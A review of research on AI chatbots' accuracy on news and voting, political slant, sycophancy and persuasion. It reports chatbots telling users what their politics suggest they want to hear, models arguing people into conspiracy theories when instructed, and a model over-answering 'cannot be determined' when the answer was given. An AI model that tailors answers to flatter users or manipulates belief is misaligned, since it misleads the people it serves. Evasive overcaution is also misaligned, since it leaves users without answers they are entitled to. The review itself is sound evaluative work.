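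De la Fuente and colleagues counted harmful omissions as failures. Of the English answers, 6% were inaccurate, 6% were outdated, and 16% were correct but left out something a voter could need, such as a deadline. They also chose states with recent changes to voting rules or a history of disputes, where mistakes are more likely. For Pennsylvania, for example, all six models stated in at least one language that officials could reject a postal ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope, although a court had ruled against that in 2025. For Arizona, five of the six gave an old deadline for fixing a mismatched signature.

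The audits' results are closer when they count the same thing. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 12% of English answers were outdated or inaccurate. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Gardner's organisation put the figure at 13.9% and found that 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of those findings.

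The wording of a question can determine whether a model mentions information it evidently has. Utah asks voters to write four identification digits on a postal ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by post, only nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check.

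Accuracy also depends on the user's language. The share of complete and accurate answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out more. In the BBC test, the chatbots scored 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. They often answered Hindi questions from English pages, and cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

Writing a full voter guide is much harder than answering a single question, because the guide has to get every race and candidate right. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to addresses in every US county. Mistakes were frequent in the more than 3,000 guides they produced. ChatGPT, for example, listed a US Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place. The chatbots often cited websites that contained wrong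 information and appeared to have been written with AI.

### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember names or mix up events, and error-free exam questions don't reflect this. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 questions about North American news and put them to four chatbots. One question was about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The BBC had described the nine people who died, but the altered question asked for the make-up of the six survivors. One answer option matched the description of the dead, and another was "insufficient information to answer".

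On ordinary questions from the same four days, these chatbots scored between 88% and 96%. The altered questions produced much lower scores.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Guessing among six options would score about 17%, so GPT-5 did barely better than chance. The second column probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary users, because Claude detected most of the false premises but often failed to choose the right option, and in a conversation its warning would still have been useful. The first column, which ranges from 36% to 80%, is closer to what matters to a reader.

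Because the gap is so large, the proportion of faulty questions in an audit can change its result. If a chatbot scores a on sound questions and b on faulty ones, and a share q of the questions is faulty, its overall score is:

(1 − q)a + qb

If one question in five contained a mistake, GPT-5's accuracy would fall from 88% to 74% and Grok 4's from 96% to 91%. Nobody has published how often real users' questions about the news contain such mistakes.

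Chatbots did far better when de la Fuente and colleagues gave them leading questions about well-known election controversies. They refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and affirmed it in 1%. Journalists and fact-checkers had covered many of those claims for years, but nobody had written a correction for a detail that researchers had just altered. The models did worse on less concrete claims. Five of the six failed to refute the claim in a question about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina.

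### The same chatbots in different audits

A chatbot that does well in one audit can come last in another. In the table below, higher is better in every column.

| Chatbot | Right option on same-day news (Suzgun and colleagues) | No factual error found (Forum AI) | Complete and accurate on voting, in English (de la Fuente and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85% | 91% | 89% |
| Claude | 90% | 59% | 64% |
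| Gemini | 94–96% | 75% | 84% |
| Grok | 95% | 57% | 66% |

ChatGPT ranks last in the first column and first in the other two. The auditors used different versions of each product, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 between the first test and the third, which may explain part of ChatGPT's rise. The tasks also differed, since answering the BBC questions depended on finding a particular recent report, while a long answer about voting has to include every condition and deadline.

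Claude's results vary in a similar way. It repeated the fewest false claims of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, but Bot Mutiny reports that it gave wrong or outdated information on a third of voting questions in October 2026. A chatbot can be good at rejecting rumours and still get dates wrong, so a single ranking for accuracy on the news would be little help to users deciding how far to trust a particular answer.

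### Chatbots compared with search engines

It is hard to judge harm from a failure rate without a comparison to what people would have found otherwise. NPR and NewsGuard provided that comparison in July 2026. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

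NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and saved the first page of results and any AI summary. Its journalists then checked whether each AI answer began by correcting the falsehood, analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three was a debunk, one that did none was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically.

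In an NPR test, chatbots debunked false stories from foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all of them rejected the premise.

| Tool | What NPR graded | Failed to challenge the false story |
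|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 answers | 12 (7%) |
| Search engines | 120 first pages of results | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries above search results | 62 summaries | A higher rate than search results |

About 45 chatbot answers did not clearly debunk a false claim, so most of those must have been muddled rather than complete failures. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video impersonating it. The answer did not mention until its sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the numbers.

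Leaving muddled answers out of the comparison is reasonable, because search engines are judged just as leniently. A results page with one good link among several false ones also passes, although the reader still has to find and click that link. But the 7% isn't evidence that chatbots have improved greatly since January, when NewsGuard's own audit put the rate at more than 28%. About a quarter of the answers in NPR's test fell short of a clear debunk, which is close to NewsGuard's figure.

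The chatbots' advantage over search engines is also uncertain. The test used only 15 stories, all in English, and Yandex supplied a quarter of the search pages. If half of the 18 failures came from Yandex, the other three engines would have failed on 9 of 90 pages, or 10%, which is much closer to the chatbots' rate. NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every story, and chatbots do worse on fabrications that nobody has checked. Google objected that such questions are "rare" and that many of the answers marked as failures still gave useful context.

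AI summaries did poorly overall, but the results varied widely between search engines. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually failed to debunk the story. DuckDuckGo's did better than Bing's but worse than Google's. Bing no longer shows summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to its owner, Microsoft. Most people who see AI summaries probably see Google's, so the combined failure rate may overstate the risk to them.

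Chatbots did better than search engines in NPR's test, which is the best available evidence on whether they make things worse for someone who looks up a rumour. The test doesn't cover people who would never have looked the rumour up, or questions about voting and same-day news, where chatbots made many of their other mistakes. The audits that found those mistakes didn't compare chatbots with search results or human readers.

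### Whether Google's summaries match their sources

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, link to web pages that are supposed to support them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested whether those pages do, using 55,393 trending searches run in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions, but less often for politically sensitive topics. The researchers divided the text into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages Google had cited.

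The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4% of the claims conflicted with a cited page, and about 7% made a point the page didn't address. An unsupported claim may still be true, so these figures measure sourcing rather than accuracy. But readers can't confirm such a claim from the cited page.

A rate per claim can look reassuringly low. If the researchers divided up every overview they collected, each contained about 13 claims. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, the share of overviews with at least one would be:

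1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 78%

The true share is probably lower, because mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers. But the calculation helps explain why audits that grade whole answers report higher failure rates. States United cites an analysis commissioned by The New York Times that put the share of unsupported answers at 37% to 56%, depending on the model behind the overviews.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found a much worse result for medical searches. It used an automated tool to check 12,175 cited statements from Google's overviews, and the sources supported only 47.1% of them. These statements, about seven per overview, were longer than the claims in the other study, so each was more likely to include something unsupported. That can't explain the whole gap. If a statement contained two claims and each had an 11% chance of being unsupported, only 21% of statements would fail, compared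 with the 52.9% that did. Medical topics may be harder to summarise, or the automated tool may have been stricter.

Xu and colleagues also found that the sites cited in the overviews were more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results. But claims drawn from more credible sites were hardly more faithful to their sources. A summary can therefore misreport a careful newspaper about as easily as a careless one, and choosing better sources would not fix this.

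### The auditors' interests

Most of these auditors have some stake in the result. NewsGuard sells data to AI companies, so evidence that chatbots repeat falsehoods also helps promote its product. The EBU's members are broadcasters whose reporting the chatbots summarise, and the BBC has threatened legal action against AI companies that copy its work without permission. Forum AI promotes its own evaluation technology. States United works with state officials and judges answers mainly by whether they refer users to a state's election website. ISD researches disinformation and recommends more independent evaluation of AI models. Two of the researchers behind the BBC test also hold positions at Together AI, which hosts open models.

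These interests are more likely to affect which questions auditors choose and what they count as a failure than how they grade a particular answer. Outsiders can check all three when the questions and answers are published with the results. Suzgun and colleagues released their code, data and results, and de la Fuente and colleagues offer theirs to researchers on request. The AI companies have the opposite interest, and they hold the records of real conversations that would show whether an auditor's questions are typical.

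### Errors from training and errors from search

None of these audits can show how many mistakes come from weak journalism in the training data. The auditors see only the final answer, which depends on the model's weights, its post-training, the developer's hidden instructions and the pages the search returned.

Suzgun and colleagues came closest to separating the causes. They had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by type, and the models attributed over 70% to retrieval errors. In another 8.2%, a chatbot found relevant evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. Training data could explain those errors, but it could also contribute to the retrieval errors, because a chatbot that finds no useful page may answer from what it learned in training. The sorting is also rough, since all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

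With search switched off, the chatbots still answered 51% to 61% of the North American questions correctly, compared with the 20% they would get by guessing. They must have inferred many of the answers from older knowledge. Training therefore helps even with questions about new events, but this result doesn't show whether better journalism in the training data would have raised the score.

The voting audit contains clearer signs of old training data. DeepSeek's model treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers and gave dates from 2024 in 15. When models cited no sources, probably because they hadn't searched, only a third of their answers were complete. Searching doesn't guarantee a current answer. Several models gave Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, misinformation about false claims both before and after it published articles on those claims.

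Out-of-date answers are a different problem from low-quality journalism. A model that learned Pennsylvania's ballot rules from a careful 2024 report could mislead a voter in 2026, even if the report was correct when it appeared.

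## How balanced and well reasoned answers on divisive questions are

Researchers can check a model's answer about a ballot deadline against a state's website, but they have no such reference for whether abortion should be legal, how many immigrants to admit or how far to restrict guns. They therefore mainly measure whether answers to these questions favour one side, and they know much less about whether the answers are well reasoned.

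### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model a political questionnaire and allow it only a few possible answers. In an early test described by the think tank Brookings, ChatGPT answered "Support" to the statement that access to abortion should be a woman's right, and "Not support" to the opposite statement. It sometimes answered the same question differently at different times.

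Testing a model for political bias by demanding one-word replies can measure behavior that ordinary users never see, because they rarely ask for such replies. A 2023 paper reported a left-wing bias in ChatGPT after putting multiple-choice questions to an outdated model that wasn't the one behind ChatGPT. TechSpot corrected its story about the paper after two Princeton computer scientists examined it. When they tried GPT-4, it declined to answer 84% of the questions.

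A model's apparent politics can depend heavily on the test. Newer models still lean left on questionnaires. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online test. But *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites another study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 Swiss referendums.

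### Stance in longer texts

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured the stance of whole texts instead. They took 212 political issues from real chatbot conversations and worded each neutrally, positively and negatively. They then inserted each version into 3,916 real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about". This gave 2,490,576 prompts, of which they used about a quarter. A language model labelled each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con".

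When the wording was neutral, each of the eight models tested in late 2024 had a usual stance on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its responses on the issue got the same label. For GPT-4o mini, that stance was for or against on 111 issues and neutral on 69. Some of these leanings are welcome, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, but at least 86 of the 111 are on other issues. The model almost always stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion but consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided.

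For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with Democratic and Republican voters who had answered the same questions on a polling website. They scored each group by the share in favour minus the share against, so scores run from −1 to +1. On average, the models' scores differed from Democrats' by about 0.3 and from Republicans' by about 0.8. But the models clearly opposed the death penalty (about −0.5) while Democrats split almost evenly (−0.04), so the models weren't simply reproducing Democrats' views.

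This method comes much closer to real use, but it still scores a careful essay and a slogan the same if they favour the same side. Some of the issues are goals rather than policies, so a model can praise "the reduction of carbon emissions" without supporting a carbon tax, and many Republicans would do the same. The models are also old, and all of them were tested on helping someone write, which isn't quite the same as answering a question.

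### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare the slant of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, two answers at a time, which produced 180,126 ratings. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), both Democrats and Republicans judged nearly all the models to favour Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

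The Democrats' ratings are the more persuasive part of this result, because people usually notice slant against their own side more readily than slant in its favour. But an answer can seem slanted without being wrong or unfair. If supporters of one party doubt a well-established fact, an answer that states it will look slanted to them. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing mostly questions about trade-offs between values. Readers also can't notice when an answer omits an argument they have never heard.

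The developers' tests all use language models as graders, which may be biased, so human ratings are a useful check. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

### Paired prompts and the developers' own tests

A fourth method is to send a model two requests that take opposite sides of the same topic, such as one for an essay supporting Democratic health policy and one for an essay supporting Republican health policy. A grader then compares the two responses. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it scores badly, even if neither response contains an error.

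Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. Some of the tested models received a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before each conversation.

| Model | Even-handedness score | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's own |
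| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's, with instructions to be even-handed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's, with instructions to be even-handed |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's own |

The comparison between Claude and GPT-5 isn't entirely fair, since only Claude had instructions to behave as the test required. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores. Gemini ranked first without a system prompt, which fits the American raters' impression.

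To check the grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the pairs, and it agreed with Claude 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. The agreement between the two models suggests the grading is consistent, but both could miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that when the models disagreed, Claude gave more weight to whether the two responses had comparable substance and presentation.

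In 2026 Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Sonnet 5, again using a Claude model as the grader. Sonnet 5 scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on even-handedness and refused 4.7% of requests. It mentioned opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic counts as an improvement. But Röttger and colleagues consider much the same behaviour a subtle distortion when the user has asked for a one-sided text. Both views are reasonable, because a student preparing for a debate may want only one side and a voter usually needs both.

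OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One charged prompt about the border includes the claim that the country is "being invaded". A GPT-5 model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

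The worst average bias score among OpenAI's older models was 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, the rate of bias among those could be as high as 10%.

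Tests like these can show whether a new version does better than the last one on the same questions, and OpenAI can also apply its test to real conversations. But each company chose its own definition of bias, prompts and grader, and can train its models to do well on them. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat its test, though they can't check OpenAI's 0.01% figure because it comes from conversations they can't see.

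Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, told Bloomberg that the AI companies are "essentially grading their own homework", according to The Star. In Forum AI's audit, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, and those from Grok mostly leaned right. Forum AI also uses AI judges, but it isn't evaluating its own chatbot.

Both developers concentrated on American politics. OpenAI also left out web search, so its test can't detect a slant that comes from the pages a chatbot finds. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's grading rules to other languages and finds that neutrality, like the slant in answers about China, varies with the language of the prompt. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), which uses pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries, two large Qwen models rejected the scenario for only one country in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at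 most 2.8% for the other models.

### When a chatbot knows the user's politics

The developers also send one prompt and grade one reply in their tests, whereas real users often reveal what they think before they ask. Timoneda tested this effect in 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In those on abortion, simulated users with views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal chatted about the subject for several turns. They then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer.

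Two language models scored each answer from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). If a system described both sides without giving its own view, Timoneda counted the answer as a refusal.

| System | Answers with no view of its own | Average views given to different kinds of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
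| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate, from only 65 answers |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

"Refusal" is a misleading word for some of these answers, because a good answer to a question of values can leave the verdict to the reader. Gemma's 100% refusal rate therefore isn't necessarily a failure. Treating users differently according to their politics is harder to defend. GPT-5.5 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, but gave strongly conservative users a position close to a compromise. Claude gave a view in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else.

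GPT-5.5's behaviour also conflicts with OpenAI's own standard, under which stating political opinions is a form of bias. Timoneda used the model through OpenAI's service for software developers, so ChatGPT, which gives the model extra instructions, may behave differently. The estimates for the systems that rarely gave a view are uncertain because they are based on few answers.

The same systems readily agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they were able to adapt to users' opinions but held back on abortion. When users moved from abortion to gun control, only Grok adapted its answers to the views they had expressed on abortion.

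Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated two possible triggers: an opinion stated by the user and a description of the user as, for example, a religious conservative. They gave 13 models the same news items about 450 political dilemmas, with neither trigger, one or both. Some models responded more to the opinion and others to the description. When the user supplied both, the models' answers generally shifted less than the sum of the two separate shifts.

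A label is the more troubling trigger because the user hasn't asserted anything. The model has to guess what such a person believes and then shift its answer towards that guess. A chatbot with access to earlier conversations has plenty to base such guesses on. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of explanations of ten political topics, one written with access to their past conversations and one without. Overall, the study found that interaction context often makes models more sycophantic.

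### Voting advice

Some users ask language models how they should vote. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on Danish politics. According to the University of Copenhagen, they had the models answer the questionnaires that Danish newspapers give to candidates. The answers placed all of the models at the centre or to the left of it.

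They then built imaginary voters from the answers of real candidates and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice.

This second experiment is stronger than a questionnaire because it has something close to a right answer. A model should usually recommend Venstre to a voter who holds exactly the views of a Venstre candidate. A simple tilt to the left doesn't explain the pattern, since Liberal Alliance is a free-market party of the right. Models might favour parties that have more distinctive programmes or appear more often in their training data. Brandl and colleagues tested what the models had learned in training, so a chatbot that looks up current party programmes might do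 better. They advise against using chatbots to choose a party.

### False balance

An answer can also be too balanced. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one, and traces it to journalists' wish to be fair. A tobacco executive described doubt as the best way to compete with facts.

On well-known scientific questions, the evidence is mostly reassuring. Timoneda had the same kind of scripted user discuss climate change with the models, and scored their answers on a scale where 10 meant agreement with the scientific consensus that people are causing serious warming. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral all averaged above 9.8, whether or not the user was a strong sceptic. Gemma avoided giving a view in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok averaged 6.8 with strong sceptics, and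 it took sceptics' side outright in a fifth to a third of its answers to them.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that none of three open models shifted to false balance when users expressed doubts about science. One of them, a Llama model, used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus. That protects accuracy, but insisting that scientists agree doesn't explain the evidence to someone who doubts it.

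Tests of even-handedness could encourage developers to build models that give false balance on factual questions. If a test gives credit for every "however", a model will score higher by adding one to an answer about vaccines as well as to one about abortion. Separating the factual parts of a question from the rest before judging balance would avoid this, but none of the main tests appears to do so claim by claim.

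### Depth of reasoning

Two equally shallow answers can pass a test of balance, so someone has to judge the arguments to find out whether the reasoning is good. A search found no study in which experts, or partisans from both sides, compared the reasoning in chatbots' answers with that in newspaper columns or social media posts.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human opinion pieces with essays that five leading models wrote on the same questions. The human pieces were 1,039 short ones from 195 debates in the New York Times and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the Boston Review. In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within the debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total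 sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, while others wrote about religious purification or about cleanliness as a cultural norm.

This comparison exaggerates the difference between one model and one columnist. The newspaper presumably invited its contributors in part because they would disagree, and nobody chose the models for that reason. When Kim and colleagues asked each model for a varied set of essays, the set covered about half of the distinct human arguments. A reader of a single column also gets only one main argument.

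Even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often used a specific case, such as the flood defences that failed in Hurricane Sandy, or a concrete measure, such as separated bicycle lanes. The models more often used general principles and phrases like "research indicates". The models also went from supporting a claim to proposing a solution more than twice as often as people did, and took a strong stance in fewer essays (63.4%, compared with 76.1% for people).

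Kim and colleagues warn that they measured variety rather than quality, and an unusual argument can be bad. They did have a language model grade the essays on 15 aspects of argument quality. When a person and a model made the same main argument, this grader preferred the model's essay in 96.2% of debates. But *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) finds that models do poorly at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so this preference is hard to interpret and may only reflect a bias toward model-written text.

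Good reasoning also includes saying how sure one is, and the models seem to err towards both too much confidence and too little. The Star reports that many of the biased or inaccurate answers about news in Forum AI's audit sounded misleadingly confident. In the opinion essays, the models hedged, although a firm claim would have been acceptable.

### A poor and a good answer about abortion

Suppose someone asks whether abortion should be legal, and a chatbot replies: "Abortion is a complex and deeply personal issue. Supporters stress a woman's right to choose, while opponents stress the value of unborn life. Ultimately, it depends on your values." Every sentence is defensible and the two sides get equal space, so the answer would probably do well on a test of even-handedness. But it tells the user only what most adults already know.

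A good answer to a question about abortion would start by distinguishing between stages of pregnancy, since few people hold the same view about a pill at six weeks and an operation at thirty weeks. It would give the relevant facts with sources, such as that more than nine in ten abortions in the United States take place in the first 13 weeks. Most medical bodies think a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before about 24 weeks, although a few researchers argue for an earlier date. The answer would report that disagreement without suggesting that expert opinion is evenly divided.

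It would then give each side's best argument. Many defenders of legal abortion say that even if a fetus has a right to life, this doesn't entitle it to use someone else's body, and that the law doesn't force a parent to donate a kidney to a dying child. Many opponents say that a fetus is already a living human being, and that size, age and dependence on others don't normally make it acceptable to kill someone.

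A thoughtful answer about abortion would include the weak points of both arguments. Defenders have to explain whether their argument still applies late in pregnancy, when the fetus could survive outside the womb. Opponents have to explain why an embryo that has never felt anything has the same claim to life as a newborn. The answer could add that someone may think abortion is wrong and still oppose a ban, because whether an act is wrong and whether it is wise to punish it are separate questions.

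The user could work out from this answer which premise they reject. The chatbot hasn't told them what to think, and a conservative and a liberal should get much the same answer. But the answer is longer than the poor one, and a user who wanted two sentences might rate it lower.

### How post-training helps and harms

Such ratings matter because developers use them in post-training to shape how a chatbot behaves. They often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If people tend to rank agreeable answers above challenging ones, the chatbot learns to agree. Timoneda describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier research finding that training on human preferences could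 worsen this tendency, and that larger models showed more of it on political questions.

Reward models may also favour familiar arguments. Kim and colleagues tested two reward models trained on human preferences. In about two-thirds to three-quarters of debates, both gave higher scores to human-written essays that made a common argument than to those that made a rare one. A developer who relied on such scores would teach a model to repeat common arguments.

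Developers can train models to give fairer answers. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude during training for answers that fit written descriptions of its character, including one about giving information on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. Instructions can also help without retraining. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, telling models to be neutral made their answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans.

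Too much caution makes answers evasive. Anthropic tests its models by giving them short passages about people of different ages, races and so on, then asking a question such as which person was forgetful. When the passage contained the answer, Claude Sonnet 5 got it right 72.4% of the time, compared with 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of the difference came from Sonnet 5 replying that the answer could not be determined. Anthropic doesn't say what caused this, and the passages aren't about politics, but a model that responded the same way to political questions would be of little use to someone asking what the evidence on gun laws shows.

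Training a model toward a well-meant goal can shift its politics. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. They can't tell whether the lean in their own results comes from partisan sources or from general aims such as kindness and fairness. The political lean of the training data could also be a cause.

A developer can also change a model's politics on purpose. xAI's leadership presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots it considered too progressive, and by 2025 Grok's answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right. Timoneda compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. When Grok 3 gave a view on abortion, it agreed with users on both sides, and strongly liberal users who pressed a second time got answers averaging 9.2 out of 10. With Grok 4.3, the average for such users was 3.9, while strongly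 conservative users still got answers close to their own position.

Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change. Most of it would not have shown up in an ordinary bias score, because the average over all answers, with refusals counted as 5, only fell from 5.10 to 4.72.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that technology executives will in effect decide the political direction of their models until there are better ways to measure bias. The Trump administration wants AI to be "free from ideological bias" but hasn't explained how to measure that. Outsiders can track changes in a model's political direction only if they test each version while it is available. Grok 3 is no longer available, and Timoneda could make the comparison only because the February conversations had been saved.

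## What AI answers do to public belief and to the supply of reporting

Grok's shift to the right, a wrong ballot deadline or a one-sided summary of a tax proposal matters to the public only if the answers change what readers believe or affect what others write and publish. Researchers have tested the effect on belief in large experiments. The evidence on publishing is thinner and consists mostly of counts and correlations.

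### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In the best-known of these experiments, a chatbot made people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give the evidence that had convinced them, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons and tried to change their minds. The others talked with it about an unrelated subject. Both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

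The conversations lasted about eight minutes on average. In the first study, belief fell by 21% among people who had argued with the model and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points. In the second study the difference was 12.3 points. The effect in the first study had not shrunk ten days or two months later.

The exact figures call for some caution because *Science* published an expression of concern about the article in 2026. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers found the inconsistencies themselves. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which cover 2,044 people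 instead of 2,190 and still show a reduction of about 20%.

Later experiments found similar effects on more political beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than a control conversation or a plain statement that the claims were wrong did. The reduction did not differ significantly whether the AI tailored its arguments to the person's information or to their values.

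A chatbot can also reduce conspiracy beliefs while a story is still new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. After talking to a model, people who held conspiratorial views about the events believed them less than control groups that discussed something else or read a fact sheet. One to two months later, only some analyses found an effect on other conspiracy beliefs.

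In all these experiments, researchers told the model to argue against the false belief. The results show that people will listen to a chatbot that corrects them, but ordinary chatbots have no such instruction, and some tend to agree with the user.

### Talking people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

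| Chatbot | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the models were about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. In the first two studies, participants also rated the misleading chatbot as more informative and more collaborative than the corrective one. The paper had no control group that went without a persuasive conversation, but earlier work with the same method found that beliefs in such groups hardly changed.

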